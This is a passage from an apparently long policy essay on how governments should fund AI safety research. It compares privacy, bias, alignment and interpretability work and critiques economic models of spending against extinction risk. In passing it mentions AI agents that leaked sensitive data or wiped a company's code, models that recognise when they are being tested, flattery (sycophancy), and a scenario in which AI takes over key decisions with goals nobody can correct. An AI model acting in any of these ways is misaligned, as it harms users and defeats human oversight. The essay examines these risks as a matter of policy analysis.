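The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after its researchers reconstructed individual records from the tables published from the 2010 census. They recovered the exact block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of 46% of the population. By matching the reconstructed records to commercial files, they correctly named about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that many of these matches could have arisen by chance, so the real danger may have been smaller.

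For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau added random noise to almost every published count below the level of state populations. In areas of about 500 people, it aimed to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share within five percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time. Figures for a single block can be badly wrong, and some blocks appear to contain children but no adults, so the bureau advised users to combine blocks. This was the first national census that a government published under a stated limit on privacy loss, although the limit was loose, with a very high ε.

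Differential privacy reduces the performance of language models more. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Its ε was at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, so adding or removing one passage could make any training outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. Google found no sign that the model had memorised its training text.

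VaultGemma scored about 11% on a trivia test, while Google's ordinary model of the same size scored about 40%. A gap is expected because VaultGemma's training method limits what it learns from any one passage, and many facts appear in only a few passages. Google compared VaultGemma's overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to individual passages rather than people, so someone whose medical history appears in 50 passages has much weaker protection than someone who appears in only one.

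So an agency can use differential privacy today to publish statistics, but no leading developer appears to train its main chatbot this way.

### Why no single fix exists for bias

Research on bias has considerably improved some narrow tools. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing sex from photographs. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months after the results came out, the same companies had cut their errors on darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first test had left out, was wrong for 31% of them, so publishing the results probably caused much of the improvement.

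In 2019, NIST extended this kind of testing to nearly 200 face-recognition programs. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or Black than when they were white, but some of the most accurate programs showed little difference. Police forces and airports could use these results to choose a better program.

Fixing bias is harder when people disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 500 of 1,000 applicants would default, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 would. The bank wants a flag to mean the same thing in both groups, so it requires that 80% of the people flagged in each group would default (a precision of 0.8). It also wants to catch the same share of future defaulters in each group, so it sets that share, the true positive rate,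 at 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group B. The software treats the groups equally by two reasonable standards and very unequally by a third. If p is the share of a group that would default, then

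false positive rate = true positive rate × p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision

When p differs between the groups, the bank can't make all three measures equal unless its software never wrongly flags anyone or never catches a defaulter. If better data let the bank cut group A's false positive rate to 5% while still catching 400 defaulters, it would wrongly flag only 25 people. Precision in group A would then rise to 400/425, or 94%, and would no longer equal precision in group B.

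Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result the year before. They were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white ones. The software's maker replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. More research could improve the predictions or check whether arrest records exaggerate the difference in reoffending, but someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

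Researchers have not agreed on how to measure bias in language models. Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to avoid prejudice still made stereotyped associations. For example, the models tended to suggest people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and people with other names for clerical ones.

BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the model is told only that they often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say "John", but so might one that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias score for a new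 model.

Researchers found that a benchmark's scores for gender bias agreed more with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias. Until better tests exist, an official can't tell from one score whether a grant has made chatbots fairer.

### Whether safety research also speeds up capabilities

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and training from human feedback is the best example. If more capable systems are more dangerous, a government could increase the risk by funding such research.

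In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. They wanted a way to train systems on goals that nobody could write as a formula. By 2022, OpenAI had used the method on language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Applying the method to a model of GPT-3's full size took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

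The same training cut invented information by about half, so it was real safety research. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, and ChatGPT's release that November set off a race to build stronger ones. The capability gain probably didn't depend on public funding for safety, because companies had strong reasons to develop such a useful method.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem across the field. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general abilities such as mathematics and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as each model's capability score. Then they checked whether models ranked in the same order on capability as on each safety benchmark.

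They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. For n models, with d the difference between a model's two ranks and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

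| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Bias, when the text gives the answer | BBQ Disambiguated | 0.77 |
| Bias in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
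| Bias, when the text does not give the answer | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Avoiding flattery | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked models' general capability. A company can improve its score on these benchmarks by building a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and warn that researchers can do the same in grant applications. They recommend funding problems that won't go away as models grow. Companies will build bigger models anyway, so this advice is close to asking whether the progress would happen without public money (additionality).

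The advice needs some care because a high correlation doesn't make a problem unimportant. A patient benefits from accurate medical answers whatever made them accurate. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) asked what the paper meant by "slope", which it doesn't define. Rank correlation doesn't show how much scores improve. If a safety score rises from 40 to 90 as models grow, companies may solve the problem without help. If it rises from 40 to 42, the correlation could be just as high, but bigger models would hardly help. A negative correlation can also change, since Anthropic has reduced flattery in its newer models.

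*Safetywashing* also left out interpretability, for lack of established benchmarks, and had no category for privacy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that safety depends on both how well a system performs a task and what it could do in the world. GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 couldn't.

Later studies broadly support the warning about benchmarks, but they do not support simply dividing benchmarks into good and bad ones. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability tests than to one another. A benchmark's scoring method also predicted its results better than its subject did. For example, results from benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree, whatever the benchmarks were meant to measure.

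Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents. In one test, models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct) with the share of unsafe records caught. A program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time and catches every unsafe record, so it scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

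They also showed that a small sample can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 when the sample grew to 18 models. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 models, but many came from the same few families, so the exact correlations in that study are also uncertain.

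A funder can test a new method more directly by applying it to a fixed model and comparing the result with a larger model that lacks it. Suppose the method raises a safety score from 60 to 75. If the larger model scores 74, the method has mostly brought forward an improvement that a larger model would have produced anyway, whereas a score of 58 would mean that increasing the model's size does not produce that improvement. The funder should also check how much the method improves general ability.

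### How the four fields compare

Nobody has added up who paid for the main results in each field, so the last column is a rough judgement based on the examples above.

| Field | Maturity | How easily funders can measure progress | Public share of the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Ready for official statistics; costly for language models | Easily: both the guarantee and the lost accuracy are numbers | Large in the census and standards; smaller in language models |
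| Bias mitigation | Good tests for narrow tools; poor ones for chatbots | Fairly easily, once someone has chosen a definition of fairness | Large, through universities and NIST |
| Alignment | Known failures are much rarer; no reliable answer to models that recognise tests | Easily for common failures, badly for rare or hidden ones | Small in training methods; larger in independent testing |
| Interpretability | Useful for investigating a model, but can't show that it is safe | Easily when there is a practical task and a simple rival method; otherwise badly | Large in early work on explanations; small in recent work on language models |

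Officials who have to justify their spending may favour fields where progress is easy to measure. That would be unfair to alignment and interpretability, where the most serious failures are the hardest to test for. Better tests would help, and they can be cheap. Desai and colleagues checked a benchmark using about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, which would cost roughly $4,200 at $4 an hour. An agency could afford a similar check before spending millions on research that it will judge by that benchmark.

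## How much spending the risks would justify

Economists often judge safety spending by putting a price on a harm and working out how much of it each dollar prevents. Two recent papers apply this method to the chance that advanced AI wipes out humanity. Both recommend spending far more than governments now spend on AI research of any kind. But the recommended amounts depend heavily on guesses, and one of the papers seems to contain an important mistake.

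### What people would pay to avoid a 1% risk

When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each life saved at about $10 million. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this $10 million figure to AI. To avoid a 1% chance of death, each person would pay up to 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or 5.9% of GDP per person, roughly the 5% that Jones cites. For the United States, 5% of GDP is about $1.4 trillion a year, more than 300 times estimated federal spending on AI research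 in 2025.

Jones reaches the $100,000 figure by counting only people alive now, so accepting it doesn't require caring about distant generations. But the figure is a ceiling, because people would pay that much only if the money removed the whole risk. A budget also has to account for how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### How effective the spending has to be

Jones's full model adds that step. Let δ be the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and ξ the share of the removable part that a full year's GDP would remove. If a country spends G years' worth of GDP in total, then

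remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)^G

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% existential risk from AI, with ten years before the danger arrives. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a total of one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. A country that spent 10% of GDP a year for those ten years would reach that total and cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

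Spending is at its best level when another dollar would be worth as much spent on consumption as on safety. Jones puts that level at 15.8% of GDP a year for the baseline. He also ran the model ten million times with random inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%.

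Those shares look too high given the model's inputs. Under the baseline assumptions, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Each person would give up $85,000 for a reduction worth $25,000, if a life is valued at $10 million.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the paper's March 2025 working draft. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but his budget covers ten years, so he compares the benefit with one year's cost when people pay for ten. Dividing the benefit by ten corrects this and has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The last column of the table applies this correction.

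| Case | Jones's share of GDP per year | With all ten years' costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | About 5% |
| 5% risk | Not given | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | Not given | 15.8% |

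After the correction, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk prevents only about 42 cents' worth of expected harm. With Jones's other baseline inputs, spending is worth its cost only once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The justified spending would probably fall to zero in most of his random runs too.

Even after the correction, the model supports heavy spending if the risk is high enough. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those numbers for the next decade should still want to spend 8–16% of GDP, though the researchers were not asked about a single decade. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would need a reason outside this model to spend even 1% of GDP.

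In each version, the justified spending falls towards zero if the risk is low, if money can't do much about it (a low φ), or if research achieves little (a low ξ). In Jones's original calculation, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if either φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value.

### What a research budget would have to achieve

One way to judge a realistic budget for AI safety research is to ask how much it must reduce the risk of extinction to justify its cost. Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of federal AI research money, which would be about $1.4 billion a year. The lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A year's spending would therefore justify its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 2.4 million, for example from 1% to 0.99996%.

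On Jones's baseline assumptions, $1.4 billion would lower the risk by about one in six million. To justify the spending, the research would have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes. That seems quite possible, because the first projects in a small field are often the best ones, and Jones's effectiveness parameter, ξ, describes spending on a scale that no country has tried. Counting the lives of people outside the United States would make the spending far easier to justify.

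A modest budget needs only a tiny effect to pass the test. But nobody could ever observe a change of one in 2.4 million, so the test doesn't help identify the projects that would achieve one.

### A planner who would give up a tenth of consumption

Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business get even larger numbers. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and split the path to disaster into four steps. Let p₁ be the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that its goals begin well but nobody can correct them when circumstances change. Then

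p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the two terms are 12.5% and 6.25%, so the chance of disaster is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the separate steps and use their own illustrative values.

They then ask what share of consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up, every year, forever, to guarantee that the AI is safe. With a 10% chance of immediate extinction, economic growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5%. When p₃ and p₄ are only 1% each, the planner would give up at least 12% under every combination of growth and discount rates they try. They describe this as at least 10% even on AI scientist Yann LeCun's very low estimate, and conclude that current underinvestment is "colossal".

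That comparison with LeCun is misleading because the 12% assumes that an AI takeover is certain. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of LeCun's view, p₁ is 50% and p₂ is 1%, so the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%. At that probability, the planner would give up roughly 0.06% to 2% of consumption, depending on growth and the discount rate.

The result also depends on how little people can consume before life is no better than death. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put it at around a dollar a year. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, the lowest figure falls from 12% to about 5%.

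Together, the two adjustments reduce the low end to about 0.03% of consumption. In the United States that is about $5 billion a year, slightly more than the federal government spends on all AI research. The adjusted figure therefore still justifies spending more, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the headline estimate.

Growiec and Prettner assume that the money removes the risk completely, so unlike Jones, they have no term for how well it works. Their result measures how much complete safety is worth, and a planner who couldn't buy that would pay less. They compare it with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, but that comparison is out of date because Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

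### What the models leave out

Neither model is about research grants, and money could reduce the risk of extinction in many other ways, such as guarding data centres, inspecting companies or paying them to slow down. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Most of that 4% was economic activity that people gave up, not money for laboratories. The closest equivalent for AI would be delaying more powerful models. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

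Jones's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that spending improves safety. Past research has made several known failures of AI systems rarer, but nobody has measured how much it lowered the chance of a catastrophe. Jones lets ξ range from 0 to 0.99 in his random runs because he doesn't know its value, but the average of those runs still depends on the range he chose.

Both models count only extinction or something close to it, so research on bias and privacy has no value in them. Brian Jackson of RAND considers some of the harms they leave out in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He expects frequent "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow for failures that no safety device can fully prevent in complex, tightly connected systems. His recent examples include agents that leaked sensitive information and one that wiped a company's code. Each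 accident might cost millions to billions of dollars, and enough of them could cancel much of the benefit of using AI.

Jackson's argument gives governments a reason to pay for reliability and privacy even if the risk of extinction is zero. However, he mostly wants countries to get better at withstanding and recovering from accidents, which may mean backup systems and emergency plans more than research. He also sets aside the question of who bears the losses, which is central to bias. If a biased hiring tool rejects one qualified applicant and the employer hires another, the first applicant's loss and the second's gain roughly cancel, so a calculation of net benefits could show almost no harm from systematic discrimination.

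Actual proposals are far smaller than the amounts the models justify. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, wants the government to coordinate $1.5 billion over five years of investment in AI that combines machine learning with explicit logical rules for safety-critical uses. That is $300 million a year, or about 0.001% of American GDP. If 1% of GDP were the right target, there would be room for about a thousand proposals of this size and almost any would pass, so an official choosing between them needs a different calculation.

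### Comparing the next grant in each field

Governments should compare what another $1 million would achieve in each field, because the total harm at stake doesn't determine where extra money would help most. Even if extinction is by far the worst outcome, an extra grant for alignment could achieve less than one for privacy if the best alignment teams already have all the money they can use.

For each field, an official would estimate the harm a project could prevent, then multiply it by the chance that the project succeeds, people adopt the result, and nobody would have produced it without the grant. The table uses invented numbers and combines those three chances into one 10% figure for bias and privacy.

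| Project costing $1 million | Harm it might prevent in a year | Assumed effect | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias: a fairer hiring tool | 2,000 people lose jobs worth $5,000 each to them: $10 million | 10% chance of preventing it all | $1 million |
| Privacy: protection for 2 million patients | 4% chance of a leak costing $200 a patient: $16 million | 10% chance of halving it | $800,000 |
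| Alignment, optimistic guess | Extinction in the US: $3.4 quadrillion | Risk falls by one in a billion | $3.4 million |
| Alignment, cautious guess | Extinction in the US: $3.4 quadrillion | Risk falls by one in ten billion | $340,000 |

Alignment ranks first under the optimistic guess and last under the cautious one. The guesses differ only by a factor of ten, and nobody has good enough evidence to choose between them. The estimates for bias and privacy are also rough, but better data could improve them within a few years.

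For bias, the official would need to know how many people a tool screens, how often employers follow its scores, and what a lost job costs the applicant. The résumé study described earlier estimated how models' scores could change hiring, but it didn't follow real applicants. When one applicant loses a job, another gets it, so she would also have to decide how much the unfairness itself matters. Economists can account for this by giving more weight to a disadvantaged group's losses, but how much more is a political choice.

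To decide how much to spend on privacy research, an official would need to know how many leaks come from AI models and how many from ordinary hacking, because differential privacy does not protect against stolen passwords. She would also need a price for each exposed record. The cost of fraud is fairly easy to estimate, but it leaves out a patient's distress when neighbours learn about the illness.

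Interpretability research is valuable mostly because it helps the other fields. If a tool for looking inside models raised the chance of success from 10% to 12% for each of ten bias projects like the one in the table, it would be worth $2 million. An official who assessed interpretability as a separate field, with its own harms to prevent, would undervalue it.

Putting the whole budget into the field with the highest estimate would be a mistake, because the guess about alignment is so uncertain. The first grants in each field are probably the most valuable, so splitting the budget loses little if the estimates are right and protects against their being badly wrong. Part of the money could pay for measuring the harms, which would make the next budget easier to divide.

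### How fast a small field can absorb money

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year including computing, that would pay for 580,000 people. About 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022, according to an estimate that Growiec and Prettner quote. Suppose there are now 5,000 and the number doubles every year, which would be very fast. The field would still need about seven years to reach 580,000, which is most of the decade in Jones's baseline.

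The $1.4 billion budget would pay for 2,800 people at the same cost per person, which is far more realistic, but reaching that number would still take time. The Alignment Project's first round gives some idea of how much money the field could use straight away. At the average grant of about £450,000, funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that UK AISI turned down would have cost £18 million. If a quarter of all rejected proposals, of which there were roughly 740, deserved funding, the total would be about £83 million.

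Applicant numbers can overstate the supply of researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports huge demand for places on a policy fellowship. Many of the applicants may be talented, but writing policy proposals is a different job from proving theorems or training models, and applying takes little effort.

Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as proof that public money can increase research without driving out private investment. But the NIH's history also shows the risk of increasing funding too quickly. Congress doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003, and universities built laboratories and hired young scientists because they expected further increases. The growth then stopped, and the share of applications that won funding fell from nearly a third to about a fifth by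 2006. Many of those young scientists struggled to start independent careers.

Steadier growth would avoid much of this waste. A programme that starts at $100 million and grows by 40% a year reaches $1.4 billion after about eight years, and the government can stop if the early results are poor. But in Jones's original calculation, a country with only five years before the danger arrives should spend 16.9% of GDP a year, compared with 10.2% for a country with twenty. A research field can't absorb that extra spending, because it can train fewer new researchers in five years than in twenty. People who expect the danger within a few years therefore have more reason to pay for better security or a delay.
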